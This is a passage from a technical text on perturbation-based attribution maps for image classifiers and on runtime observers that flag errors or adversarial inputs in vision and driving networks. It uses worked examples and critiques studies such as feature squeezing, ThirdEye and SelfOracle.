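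Occlusion, LIME and RISE need only query access. Ribeiro and colleagues allow f_c to be a yes-or-no indicator, so LIME works even on a model that returns only a label. Occlusion and RISE can also use such an indicator, but their maps are coarser because a patch that lowers the "speed limit" score from 0.80 to 0.60 doesn't change the label.

### The smallest deletion mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, search for the smallest region whose deletion makes the score collapse. Their mask m has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 1 keeps the pixel and 0 deletes it. They try three kinds of deletion. A constant deletion blends the pixel with an average colour μ₀, giving m(u)x(u) + (1 − m(u))μ₀. A noise deletion uses a random value in place of μ₀, and a blur deletion smooths the image around the pixel. If Φ(x; m) is the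 altered image, the basic problem is

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c(\Phi(x; m)).$$

The first term is the total amount deleted, weighted by λ. On the sign with one sticker, take λ = 0.05 and let the mask delete only whole cells. Deleting the sticker's cell gives a total of 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15, deleting nothing gives 0.80, and deleting both bottom cells gives 0.10 + 0.06 = 0.16. The search picks the lowest total, so it returns the sticker. With λ = 0.01 it would delete both left-hand cells too, since each lowers the score by more than 0.01. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, explains that a later version of the method fixes the area of the mask instead, which removes this dependence on λ.

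The full objective has two more ingredients:

$$\min_{m}\; \lambda_1 \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \sum_{u} \lVert \nabla m(u) \rVert_\beta^\beta + \mathbb{E}_\tau\bigl[f_c(\Phi(x(\cdot - \tau); m))\bigr].$$

The sparsity term is the same as before. The smoothness term, known as total variation, grows with the differences between neighbouring mask values, so it penalises ragged masks. Fong and Vedaldi set the exponent β to 3 in most of their experiments. The last term averages the score over small random shifts τ between image and mask. This jitter keeps the result from depending on exact pixel alignment. They also optimise a coarse mask of 28 × 28 values and enlarge it.

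Fong and Vedaldi's masks can reveal that a network has learned the wrong association. In a photograph that the network labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask covered the spoon and not the jar of sauce. Blurring the spoon by hand lowered the score more than blurring the jar did. Fong and Vedaldi looked at some of the training images for this class and found more spoons than jars.

The method needs more than query access, even though its paper's title includes the words "Black Boxes". It improves the mask by gradient descent, which requires backpropagating the score through the network to the mask. Petsiuk and colleagues list it among the methods that require access to the model's internals. A buyer could estimate the gradient from queries, but with 784 mask values that would take hundreds of queries for each of the 300 steps. Fong and Vedaldi call their method "model-agnostic", meaning that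 it does not depend on a particular architecture.

### When the patch causes the change

All four methods infer that a region contained evidence because the output changed when the region was removed. But a photograph with a grey square in it is out-of-distribution. The network probably never saw one in training, so the output may have changed because of the square. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, object that such methods end up measuring how a classifier responds to images outside its training distribution. An observer meant to detect inputs that a network can't handle competently would then be relying on the network's answers to such inputs.

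*Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (Qiu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites a handwritten-digit classifier that was 91% confident about an image of pure noise. Hiding a region can also create new evidence. According to Petsiuk and colleagues, a classifier may mistake an oval piece of a photograph on a plain background for a balloon because of its outline.

In the sign example, the same grey square covered the other three cells without changing the label, so grey squares do not generally make this classifier output "stop". But the effect could still depend on the square's position. For example, a grey corner might happen to resemble part of another sign. Getting the same result with blur or noise instead of grey would make such a coincidence less likely.

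The problem is worse for a method that searches for a mask, because the search will exploit any peculiarity of the network that lowers the score. Networks learn from natural images, and certain inputs that almost never occur in normal use drive them to nonsensical outputs. Fong and Vedaldi write that their own basic objective is "strongly attracted" to such artifacts. In one of their examples, the mask added structured swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, which used a constant deletion, it added sharp shapes to the sky and left the pole it should have deleted. Constant and noise deletions are more prone to this than blur because they can produce sharp colour contrasts.

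They introduced the jitter and the smoothness term to suppress these artifacts, and used blur for most of their results. They then tested simplified versions of the learned masks on 5,000 images with all three kinds of deletion, and the scores dropped quickly in each case. This is good evidence that the drop came from the regions deleted rather than the particular fill, though all three fills look unnatural and might share some artifacts.

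Chang and colleagues also found that searching for the smallest region whose removal lowers a score produced more artifacts than searching for the smallest region that is enough to keep the score high. They suspect that the first task is too easy, because their classifier had 1,000 classes and an image can lose its label by moving towards any of the other 999.

### Plausible infill

If the trouble is that a grey square looks unnatural, an observer can fill the hole with something that could have been there. For a region r, Chang and colleagues define the quantity of interest as

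$$p(c \mid x_{\setminus r}) = \mathbb{E}_{x_r \sim p(x_r \mid x_{\setminus r})}\bigl[f_c(x_r, x_{\setminus r})\bigr],$$

the model's average score over all plausible contents of r, given the rest of the image. For the stickered sign, the plausible contents are mostly pieces of ordinary stop sign. A generative model, which learns from examples to produce similar images, supplies the samples.

They compared three simple fills (average colour, blur and random colours) with three that use the surrounding pixels. The most elaborate of these was a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. On 1,971 photographs, the maps made with this fill had the smallest share of important pixels outside the box that people had drawn around the object. The search for the mask requires gradients, as in Fong and Vedaldi's method, but the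 fill doesn't, so an observer with only query access can combine it with occlusion or LIME.

The need for a good fill is particularly clear in medical images, because a black or blurred patch in a scan does not represent healthy tissue. *Interpretable explanations of black box classifiers applied on medical images* (Uzunova, Ehrhardt and colleagues, 2019) therefore defines deletion as replacement by healthy-looking tissue, which a variational autoencoder (VAE) generates. A VAE has an encoder, which compresses an image into a probability distribution over short codes, and a decoder, which turns a code from that distribution back into an image. Training adjusts both so that the result resembles the original while the distributions stay close to a simple standard one.

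Uzunova and colleagues trained their VAE only on healthy images. Given a scan with a lesion, it should return a version without the lesion, because it never learned to reproduce one. They replaced suspicious regions in retinal and brain scans with parts of this version, and report better explanations than four established methods produced. A carmaker could likewise train a VAE on clean traffic signs and use it to remove stickers from images of signs. The method works only if the designers know in advance what a normal input looks like.

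In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) checked whether the fill disturbs the model. They used inpainting, which fills a hole to match its surroundings, on mammograms. Their classifier separated scans with and without masses with an AUROC of 0.89. Filling random holes in healthy tissue lowered the AUROC only to 0.88, so the fill itself had little effect, while replacing the masses lowered it to 0.83. An observer could run the same check with any fill, including grey, by applying it to regions known to be irrelevant.

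On images of 576 × 448 pixels, the centres of the regions that Major and colleagues' search found were on average 137 pixels from the centres of the masses that radiologists had marked. Two methods that use the network's internals were further off at every setting tested. Major and colleagues did not compare inpainting with blur or noise, which they considered unsuitable for mammograms, so the experiment does not measure how much inpainting improved the maps.

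Researchers disagree about whether infill keeps images in distribution. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* describes generatively filled images as in-distribution. Four years earlier, Qiu and colleagues had argued that an image can look plausible to a person and still lie outside the distribution. They also objected that infill replaces a feature with a synthetic one rather than just removing it. A generator trained on many stickered signs, for instance, might paint a new sticker over the old one.

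Later generators are more powerful but can introduce new evidence. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) fills regions using Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, prompted to draw the class that the classifier ranked second. The method fills at most half of the image because the generator often just adds another object when more is filled. The test is also limited to classes that Stable Diffusion can draw, which excludes some fine-grained ones.

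Qiu and colleagues propose keeping the grey patches but giving less weight to the model's outputs for them. They give every altered copy an inlier score between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the copy is to belong to the original distribution, and multiply the model's output by this score before computing the map. They report that this improves occlusion, LIME and RISE. The method puts an anomaly detector inside an observer that explains a model. The detector uses the features of a trained classifier, so a buyer without access to the model would have to train a separate network on its own images.

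### Tests of faithfulness

An attribution map is faithful if the regions it ranks highly are the ones that determine the model's output. Many studies instead test whether the map falls on the object that people marked in the image. Petsiuk and colleagues point out that such a test penalises a map for correctly showing that a model answered "car" because of the road. This matters for observers because, when a model is misled, the region that determines its output is somewhere it should not be. The same problem weakens the comparison of fills by Chang and colleagues, who counted everything outside the object's box as an artifact.

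Petsiuk and colleagues proposed two tests that do not use human markings. The deletion test removes pixels from most to least important and plots the model's score against the share removed. A small area under the curve means the map ranks the decisive pixels near the top. For the sign with one sticker, deleting the cells in this order gives scores of 0.80, 0.10, 0.06, 0.04 and 0.05, and an area of about 0.16. Deleting them in the opposite order gives an area of about 0.69. The insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first, so a large area is good.

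They obtained these results for ResNet50, a standard image classifier, on photographs from ImageNet.

| Method | Access | Deletion area (lower is better) | Insertion area (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding occlusion | Queries | 0.142 | 0.662 |
| LIME | Queries | 0.122 | 0.694 |
| RISE | Queries | 0.108 | 0.727 |
| Grad-CAM | Internals | 0.123 | 0.677 |

RISE did best, even outperforming a method that uses the network's internals. But it used 8,000 masked images per photograph, whereas LIME used 1,000 samples. The deletion test also sets pixels to a constant value, much as RISE does when it darkens them, so it has the same artifact problem as the methods it evaluates. Qiu and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw in the test. Chang and colleagues avoided constant values by filling the deleted pixels with their generative adversarial network. Their method then came out ahead,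 but they acknowledge that this might be expected because it had used the same network to find the pixels. Two simpler context-based fills also beat the older fills in that test, which makes the result more credible.

*Do RUL explanations hold up?* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) applied the deletion test to networks that predict from sensor readings how many operating cycles an aircraft engine has left. Zeroing the 20% of readings that occlusion ranked highest changed the prediction by about 35 cycles on average. Integrated Gradients, which needs the network's gradients, produced the same change. Ranking the readings by attention weights, internal values that some networks use to combine their inputs, produced a change of only 13 cycles, but those weights came from a different network. In a smaller test on engines with six operating conditions, occlusion produced larger changes than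 Integrated Gradients, 61 cycles against 42 on one dataset and 52 against 35 on another.

These results suggest that an observer with only query access loses little, at least for this purpose. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) turns the comparison into a routine check, with RISE as a control. If a method that reads the model's internals does no better than RISE, the internals have not made the map more faithful. However, no single test is conclusive. *Looking deeper into interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging* (Rahman, Calhoun and Plis, 2023) reports that explanation methods often disagree and that neuroimaging has no agreed way to validate them.

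### Whether repeated runs find the same region

Occlusion with a fixed patch and grid returns the same map every time if the model gives the same answer to the same query. LIME and RISE draw random samples, so their maps vary between runs. *Green LIME* (2025) calls this instability the most frequent criticism of LIME. Fixing the random seed makes the runs identical, but the map still depends on which samples that seed produces.

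*Inpainting Insights* (2026) measured the variation by explaining each of 100 images ten times with the same superpixels. It compared how the runs ranked the ten most important superpixels using Kendall's W, which is 0 if the runs do not agree on the order and 1 if they agree completely. The average was 0.889 for LIME with its usual fill, and 0.852 and 0.723 for two versions that fill the hidden superpixels by inpainting. The more natural fills did not make the explanations more repeatable, and one version was clearly worse.

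For RISE, agreement between runs depends heavily on the number of masks. *GeoXplain* (2026) applied it to weather-forecasting models and compared maps from independent sets of masks. Their average correlation was about 0.06 with 32 masks and 0.68 with 1,024. The test covered only nine cases, and *GeoXplain* calls it preliminary. Petsiuk and colleagues used at least 4,000 masks and got nearly identical deletion and insertion scores in three runs. But those scores are averages over many images, and a few of the individual maps still contained a lot of background noise.

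Such figures describe the whole map or a long ranking, while an observer mainly needs the top region. That region is easier to reproduce if it stands out. Suppose an observer explained the sign with one sticker using 32 randomly drawn masks instead of all 16 possible ones. The sticker's cell would come first in roughly 99 runs out of 100. The other three cells differ so little that the observer would often rank them in the wrong order even with 1,024 masks. Two maps may therefore have a low correlation only because their unimportant regions are ordered differently. If no region stands out, the top one can change from run to run, and an observer should not read much into it.

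Engineers can tell which situation they are in by repeating the explanation. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) measures how clearly the scores of different features separate over repeated runs. Its estimates for LIME depended little on the number of runs, though on one dataset, five runs made the features look somewhat further apart than they were.

A map can also change when the input or the model changes. Nguyen and colleagues tested both with occlusion. When they added 5% noise to the sensor readings, the orders of importance before and after had a Spearman's rank correlation of 0.98, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. They then trained the same network again from a different random starting point, and the correlation between the two networks' maps was only 0.56. The attention weights also scored 0.98 in the noise test but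 did poorly in the deletion test, so stability under noise did not indicate faithfulness.

Two networks with similar accuracy can rely on different parts of the input, and a faithful map should show that difference, so the figure of 0.56 does not mean that occlusion made mistakes. A supplier's update can therefore move the responsible regions even if the new network is just as accurate. If the carmaker keeps a record of where those regions normally lie, it has to remake that record for each version.

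## From a perturbed input to an alarm

Covering a patch of the image may show that the road network marks a pedestrian because of that patch. The car cannot brake on this information alone, because correct outputs also depend on some part of the image. Covering a real pedestrian removes the mark just as covering a reflection in a puddle does. The observer still needs a score that separates wrong outputs from right ones, and a threshold on that score for raising an alarm.

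An observer can base its anomaly score on how much the output changes when the input is perturbed, where the responsible region lies, or how far the attribution map departs from earlier maps.

### Sensitivity to a small change

In *Feature Squeezing*, Xu, Evans and Qi (2017) argue that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, which gives attackers room to hide changes. Their observer removes some of this detail from copies of the image and sends the original and the copies to the classifier. If the outputs differ a lot, it treats the image as adversarial.

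They remove detail by rounding colour values to a coarser scale, replacing each pixel with the median of a small window around it, or averaging patches that look alike. For handwritten digits, the coarsest rounding turns every pixel fully dark or fully bright, with the cut-off at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker raises a pixel from 0.1 to 0.4, the copy still shows it as 0. Rounding does little against attacks that change a few pixels drastically, but the median filter removes many of these isolated changes.

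Let g(x) be the list of class probabilities for the image x, and let x₁ to x_K be the altered copies. The score is

$$s(x) = \max_{k}\, \lVert g(x) - g(x_k) \rVert_1 ,$$

where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences over all classes. It is 0 if no copy changes the output, and 2 if one of them moves all the probability to a different class. For comparison, hiding the sticker on the stop sign in the earlier example gives a score of 1.4 if the other classes stay the same.

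Xu and colleagues set the threshold using only ordinary images, so that no more than 5% of them exceeded it. They then tested the observer on other ordinary images and on successful attacks.

| Images | Threshold | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0029 | 98.2% | 4.0% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 1.14 | 84.5% | 4.9% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNet) | 1.21 | 85.9% | 8.3% |

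These rates are probably a little optimistic, because Xu and colleagues tried several combinations of alterations for each collection and reported the best. Photographs are much harder than digits, as the thresholds show. The alterations hardly change the model's output for ordinary digits, but about one ordinary CIFAR10 image in twenty scores above 1.14, meaning more than half of the probability moves to other classes. A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses considerably more attacks. At a false alarm rate of 1.3% on CIFAR10, the observer caught only 62% of the successful attacks.

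Kantaros, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *VisionGuard*, use a single altered copy, which they make by saving the image as a high-quality JPEG file. JPEG compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice. To compare the two outputs p and q, they use the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D(p,q) = \sum_{c} p_c \log \frac{p_c}{q_c},$$

which is 0 when the outputs are identical. D(p,q) and D(q,p) usually differ, and the score is the smaller of the two. If compression changes the probabilities of two classes from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.6 and 0.4, for example, the divergences are 0.23 and 0.31, so the score is 0.23.

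Kantaros and colleagues compute an ROC curve on ordinary images and attacked versions of them, then choose the threshold that comes closest to a detection rate of 1 and a false alarm rate of 0. This method requires examples of attacks and does not account for how rare attacks are in deployment. On handwritten digits, the AUROC ranged from 0.57 to 0.96, depending on the type and strength of the attack.

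Both observers need only query access, as long as the model returns class probabilities. If it returns just a label, they can only check whether the label changes. For the road network, the carmaker could count the pixels that change class, but many harmless changes are likely along the edges of objects.

An observer can also turn the question around and measure how large a change the output survives. The local robustness radius of an input is the length of the smallest change that gives it a different label,

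$$r(x) = \min \{\, \lVert \delta \rVert : f(x+\delta) \neq f(x) \,\},$$

where f(x) is the label. The observer raises an alarm if r(x) is below a chosen limit. Queries can prove that the radius is small, because any altered copy with a different label sets an upper limit on it. They can't prove that it is large, since a failure to find such a copy does not mean that none exists.

Random changes are a particularly poor way to search for the smallest change that alters the label. An image of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 colour values. If the boundary between two classes is flat, a random change typically moves the image towards or away from it by only about 1/390 of the change's length. The smallest change that alters the label may therefore be hundreds of times smaller than any that random trials find. Proving a lower limit on a network's radius generally requires access to its weights.

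### Sensitive but right, stable but wrong

Houben and colleagues treat a model's drastic reaction to a slight change in its input as a possible sign that the model has been misled. When the change is too slight to alter the correct label, a change in the model's label means that at least one of its two labels is wrong. But the observer cannot determine which one, and the car uses only the label for the original image. If the model's label stays the same, either both labels are right or both are wrong.

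Outputs near a class boundary are sensitive even when they are correct. For example, a classifier might give the probability that an image shows a person as 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and an alteration might lower z by 0.5. At z = 0.2, the probability falls from 0.55 to 0.43, which changes the label and gives a score of 0.25 on Xu and colleagues' scale. At z = 5, it falls from 0.993 to 0.989, and the score is below 0.01. If the first image shows a pedestrian at dusk and the second shows a dog, the observer's score is about 29 times higher for the correct output than for the wrong one.

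The experiments with feature squeezing contain both kinds of case. The median filter lowered the accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 images from 94.8% to 89.3%, so it must have changed the label from right to wrong for at least 5.5% of the images, although nobody had attacked them. The combined observer caught only 21% of the CIFAR10 images that one of the oldest and simplest attacks had turned into errors. For the other 79%, the network's output was wrong but fairly stable. Xu and colleagues suspect that this attack makes larger changes than newer ones do, and that feature squeezing is better suited to small changes.

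An alteration reveals an error only if it removes the cause. Kantaros and colleagues limit their method to small changes in pixel values and exclude physical changes, such as a sticker on a stop sign, which would still be there after compression. A compressed image of a dog would also still show a dog, and the road network has no class for dogs. Likewise, the classifier that recognised chocolate sauce by the spoon would presumably rely on the spoon in both the original and the compressed image.

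A large score shows that the output depends on detail that the alteration removed. The score is most informative when the model was confident, because a correct and confident output should not depend on such detail. For outputs near a decision boundary, the score adds little because the low top probability already indicates uncertainty.

If an attacker has altered one image in a thousand, an observer with the ImageNet rates in the table raises about 97 false alarms for each genuine one. Xu and colleagues count every alarm on an ordinary image as false. But their network misclassifies about 30% of ordinary ImageNet images, so some of those alarms would be genuine for an observer meant to flag errors of any kind.

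An attacker who knows how the observer works can look for inputs that fool both the observer and the model, so detection rates measured on attacks made without that knowledge may be far too high for such an attacker. In 2021, Florian Tramèr proved a theorem that links detecting these inputs to the older problem of making the classifier itself robust. Suppose a classifier with an observer labels an ordinary input x correctly without raising an alarm, and for every input within a distance ε of x, it either gives the correct label or raises an alarm. Then there is a classifier without an observer that correctly labels every input within ε/2 of x.

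The proof's classifier takes an input z, searches all inputs within ε/2 of z for one that raises no alarm, and returns that input's label. If z lies within ε/2 of x, the search must succeed, because x is in range and raises no alarm. Any input it finds is at most ε from x and raises no alarm, so its label must be correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but the theorem shows that robust detection at one distance implies, in principle, robust classification at half that distance. Researchers have found robust classification very difficult, so a claim that a simple observer stops all small attacks deserves suspicion.

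### Whether the responsible region is plausible

An observer can also check whether the responsible region lies on the object that the model names. The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes work by Nowak and colleagues on a network that detects charging stations for buses. They used heat maps (attribution maps shown as colours) to identify spurious detections and to augment the training data to make the network more robust.

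To automate such a check, an observer could compute the share of the attribution that falls inside the outline B of the object,

$$q(x) = \frac{\sum_{u \in B} \max(a(u), 0)}{\sum_{u} \max(a(u), 0)},$$

where a(u) is the attribution of pixel u. It would raise an alarm when q(x) falls below a limit taken from correct outputs. If the spoon accounts for 0.6 of the attribution for "chocolate sauce" and the jar for 0.2, with nothing else contributing, q is 0.25.

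The outline has to come from a source other than the road network's own map, such as a laser scanner or a second network. If the road network mistakes a reflection for a pedestrian, the responsible region probably lies exactly on the pixels it marked as "pedestrian", so an outline taken from its own map would make the error look plausible. But an observer that has a separate source can often check directly whether an object is there.

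Even with a perfect outline, the check can miss errors and raise false alarms. The sticker lies on the stop sign, so the attribution for "speed limit" falls inside the outline of a traffic sign and passes the check. A dog labelled as a person also passes, since the attribution falls on the dog. A model that correctly recognises a car partly by the road beneath it may fail. The check is therefore best suited to models that label a whole image and may have relied on its background.

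Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust Deep Neural Networks?*, compare heat maps with each other, so they don't need an outline. Their networks label images of the surfaces of commutators, which are parts of electric motors, as defective or sound. The observer examines only the images labelled sound, because missed defects are the dangerous errors.

It makes one heat map for "defect" and one for "sound" using Grad-CAM, and a third using FullGrad, a method that highlights whatever stands out from the background, regardless of class. It reduces each map to its highlighted area, E_defect, E_sound and E_full. The score is

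$$\Delta\mathrm{IoU} = \mathrm{IoU}(E_{\text{defect}}, E_{\text{full}}) - \mathrm{IoU}(E_{\text{sound}}, E_{\text{full}}),$$

where IoU measures the overlap of two regions, as in mIoU. If the network has noticed a defect but not given it enough weight, whatever stands out should coincide with the evidence for "defect". With overlaps of 0.5 and 0.1, for instance, the score is 0.4, and the observer raises an alarm because this is above its threshold of 0.2. Dong and colleagues also tried an "adversarial enhancement" that first shifts the image slightly in the direction that raises the score for "defect", so that faint defects stand out more.

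The following results are for the larger of the two image collections. The second network has an extra attention module, which learns how much weight to give different features.

| Network | Observer | Missed defects caught | Sound parts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Confidence below 0.95 | 2 of 19 | 13 of 887 |
| Plain | Heat-map overlap | 10 of 19 | 64 of 887 |
| Plain | Overlap after enhancement | 17 of 19 | 468 of 887 |
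| With attention | Heat-map overlap | 10 of 14 | 118 of 881 |
| With attention | Overlap after enhancement | 14 of 14 | 631 of 881 |

Dong and colleagues conclude that confidence cannot show whether the model has made a mistake, which is a stronger conclusion than the table supports. About 13% of the alarms from the confidence check were genuine, compared with about 14% of those from the overlap score. The overlap score caught more defects, but it also raised about five times as many alarms. A higher confidence threshold might also have caught more defects, so a fair comparison would set both observers to the same false alarm rate.

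With enhancement, the observer caught all 14 defects that the second network had missed, but a factory would have to re-examine 645 of the 895 parts that the network had passed to find them. This may still be worthwhile if a missed defect could kill someone. A buyer with only query access could not use the score in this form, because Grad-CAM and FullGrad need gradients and values from inside the network.

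### Unusual attribution maps

An observer can also treat attribution maps as data and learn what they look like when the model works well. *Predicting Model Failure using Saliency Maps in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes a second network that predicts a driving network's steering error from such maps. The maps gave better predictions than the camera images did. Training such a predictor, however, requires examples of the driving network's errors.

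Stocco, Nunes and colleagues (2022), in *ThirdEye*, removed this requirement by learning only from normal driving. They monitored DAVE-2, a network that turns a camera image into a steering angle. For each image, ThirdEye computes the gradient of the angle with respect to every pixel, repeats this for 20 noisy copies and averages the results. It then reduces the map to a single number, for which Stocco and colleagues tried three options:

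- the average value of the map, since they expected attention to be weaker and more scattered during bad driving;
- the average change from the previous map, because a network whose attention keeps shifting may be uncertain;
- the error that an autoencoder makes when it reconstructs the map, after learning to reproduce maps from normal driving.

ThirdEye takes the highest or the average score within a one-second window. Stocco and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a curve for positive values, to the scores from normal driving. They set the threshold at the distribution's 95th percentile, accepting a false alarm rate of 5% in normal conditions.

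The evaluation compared ThirdEye with SelfOracle, an observer that scores the camera image by how badly an autoencoder reconstructs it. Both had to predict, one to three seconds in advance, when the simulated car would leave the road. The 349 failures came from bad weather and darkness, or from networks in which a program had introduced typical development faults, such as wrong training labels. The table gives the averages over the three warning times. ThirdEye scored the change between maps, and both observers used the highest score in the window.

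| Cause of failure | ThirdEye: detection rate | SelfOracle: detection rate | ThirdEye: precision | SelfOracle: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe weather or darkness | 100% | 87% | 30% | 23% |
| Milder weather | 96% | 98% | 34% | 23% |
| Faulty network | 100% | 74% | 69% | 48% |
| Average | 99% | 86% | 44% | 31% |

ThirdEye missed very few failures, but more than half of its alarms were false. In milder weather, SelfOracle caught slightly more failures, but a larger share of its alarms were false. The two detectors differed most on faulty networks. One faulty network drove straight on at a bend. ThirdEye's score rose a few seconds before the car left the road, whereas SelfOracle reacted only after the car had left it, because the camera images had looked normal until then.

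The result for faulty networks may be less impressive than it looks. Stocco and colleagues set the threshold on maps from the original network and then applied it to the faulty ones. Networks with different weights can have quite different attribution maps even when they perform equally well, as the experiment with aircraft engines showed. ThirdEye may therefore have responded to the change of network rather than to a coming failure. The detection rate hardly depended on the warning time, which fits this explanation. To rule it out, one would have to count the alarms on retrained networks that drive well.

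Stocco and colleagues also report that ThirdEye's F3 score, which combines precision and detection rate but gives more weight to detection rate, is 49% higher than SelfOracle's. Part of this gap comes from SelfOracle's reported F3 of 33% in severe weather, but applying the formula to the average precision and detection rate in the table gives about 68%. Averaging over separate simulations may explain some of the difference. With 68%, SelfOracle's overall F3 would be about 69% instead of 57%, still below ThirdEye's 85% but much closer to it.

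*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) uses SelfOracle to represent black-box monitoring and ThirdEye to represent white-box monitoring. SelfOracle needs only the camera images, while ThirdEye also needs gradients. The carmaker therefore cannot learn from this comparison how an observer based on occlusion maps would perform.

Roy, Cobb and colleagues, in *Runtime Monitoring of Deep Neural Networks Using Top-Down Context Models*, combine attributions with values from the hidden layers. They describe a joint model of a network's inputs, outputs and explanations. What they build for image classifiers is simpler. For each class, they record the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the features in the layer before the softmax, and do the same for the attributions of those features. For a new image with the values v, they compute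 the Mahalanobis distance

$$d = \sqrt{(v-\mu)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (v-\mu)},$$

which measures how far v is from the mean in relation to the usual spread. The observer raises an alarm if the distance for either the features or the attributions exceeds the 95th percentile of its values in the training data. With two such checks, between 5% and 10% of the training images would raise an alarm. Because the distances are separate, the observer misses unusual combinations of features and attributions that are each normal on their own.

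Roy and colleagues compared this observer with an existing detector based on the Mahalanobis distance in five tests on images from unfamiliar collections. With thresholds set to accept 95% of ordinary images, their observer rejected more unfamiliar images in three tests and fewer in two. The largest gain was from 73% to 84%, and the largest loss was from 97% to 94%. Its AUROC was higher in only one test. These results give little reason to think that attributions add much to the features. The tests also did not measure whether the observer detects wrong outputs.

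Ferreira and colleagues mention another such monitor, which builds a map by tracing the hidden layers backwards and compares it with maps of training images of the same class. They warn that published results on monitors conflict, and that one comparison found several methods unsatisfactory despite good results in their original papers.

The buyer of a black box could replace some of these ingredients. ThirdEye's summary scores work on any map, including one from occlusion or RISE, but the carmaker would have to collect new maps from normal driving and set a new threshold. Random masks would also make the maps vary more from one frame to the next, which could trigger an alarm based on the score that measures change between maps. Query access provides no substitute for the features that Roy and colleagues use.

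Mougan Navarro's thesis, *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025), examines many attributions together, mainly for models that use tabular data. The thesis defines explanation shift as a difference between how the model's predictions are explained on the training data and on new data. The attributions can be Shapley values, which average a feature's contribution over all the orders in which features can be added, or come from LIME. Both methods can work from queries alone.

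A classifier two-sample test can measure the shift in attributions. Engineers train a second classifier to distinguish old attributions from new ones, then compute its AUROC on held-out examples. They set the alarm threshold above 0.5, at a value the AUROC would rarely reach by chance given the window size.

Suppose a lender's model adds an applicant's income and savings and ignores their age. If applicants get older but are otherwise the same, the attributions stay the same even though the inputs shift, so the observer does not raise a needless alarm. If every applicant's income rises by one unit and their savings fall by one, the predictions stay the same, but the attributions for the two features move in opposite directions. Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift is a more sensitive indicator of changes in a model's behaviour than methods that compare data distributions.

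A sensitive indicator can still go off when nothing is wrong. In the example, the lender's predictions may be just as good after incomes and savings change. The indicator can also fail to go off when the predictions get worse. If a recession makes people with the same income and savings more likely to default, the inputs, predictions and attributions can all stay the same, so comparing attributions will not reveal the problem.

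## Detecting an anomaly in a single input or output

To detect anomalies, an observer of the road network needs a description of "normal" that a program can check. For camera images, one common solution is an autoencoder.

### Autoencoders

An autoencoder is a network that learns to return its own input. Its encoder compresses an image x into a much shorter code, and its decoder turns the code back into an image x′. The code is too short to hold every possible image, so during training the network has to rely on regularities that the training images share. Images with the same regularities come back almost unchanged, while others come back distorted. The reconstruction error measures the distortion. For an image with n colour values, it is usually the mean squared error,

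$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - x'_i)^2 .$$

Suppose every training image has just two pixels, equally bright, with values between 0.4 and 0.8. An autoencoder can then use the average of the two pixels as its code and output that average for both. It returns the image (0.6, 0.6) unchanged. It returns (0.9, 0.1) as (0.5, 0.5), a mean squared error of 0.16. But it also returns the black image (0, 0) unchanged, although nothing like it occurred in training.

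*Autoencoder Watchdog Outlier Detection for Classifiers* (Bui and Marks, 2020) describes an autoencoder's reconstruction error geometrically. The training images lie on a low-dimensional surface within the space of all possible images, and the error is roughly an input's distance from that surface. An image unlike the training images can lie on the surface by coincidence, so a low error does not prove that an input is normal.

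Their "neural network watchdog" protects a classifier of handwritten digits. They trained an autoencoder on 50,000 digits and measured its error on a scale from 0 to 28. The error averaged about 2.4 for new digits and 7.9 for pictures of clothes. Cheng and colleagues had used the same two collections to show that a digit classifier can be very confident about clothes, so the watchdog detects anomalies that a confidence check can miss. The test is easy, though, because clothes fill much more of the picture than pen strokes do. Counting bright pixels would probably separate many of the images too.

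### SelfOracle

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco and Calzana (2019) used autoencoders to predict when a simulated car would crash or leave the road. They defined failures by what happened to the car because nobody knows the correct steering angle for each camera image. Their observer, SelfOracle, later served as the comparison for ThirdEye.

SelfOracle sets its threshold without any examples of failure:

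1. The engineers record images during normal driving, train the autoencoder on them and compute the reconstruction error of each.
2. They fit a gamma distribution to these errors. If the error at each colour value is roughly normally distributed around zero, the sum of the squared errors approximately follows a gamma distribution.
3. They choose an acceptable false alarm rate ε and set the threshold at $\theta = F^{-1}(1-\varepsilon)$, where F is the cumulative distribution. A share ε of normal errors should then exceed θ.
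4. While the car drives, SelfOracle averages the error over the last few frames, so that one odd frame does not raise an alarm.

In one example, the fitted distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, which gives a mean error of 0.038. The threshold is then 0.056 for ε = 5% and 0.065 for ε = 1%. This procedure controls only the false alarm rate in normal conditions. The detection rate depends on how far the errors rise before a failure, which engineers cannot learn from normal data.

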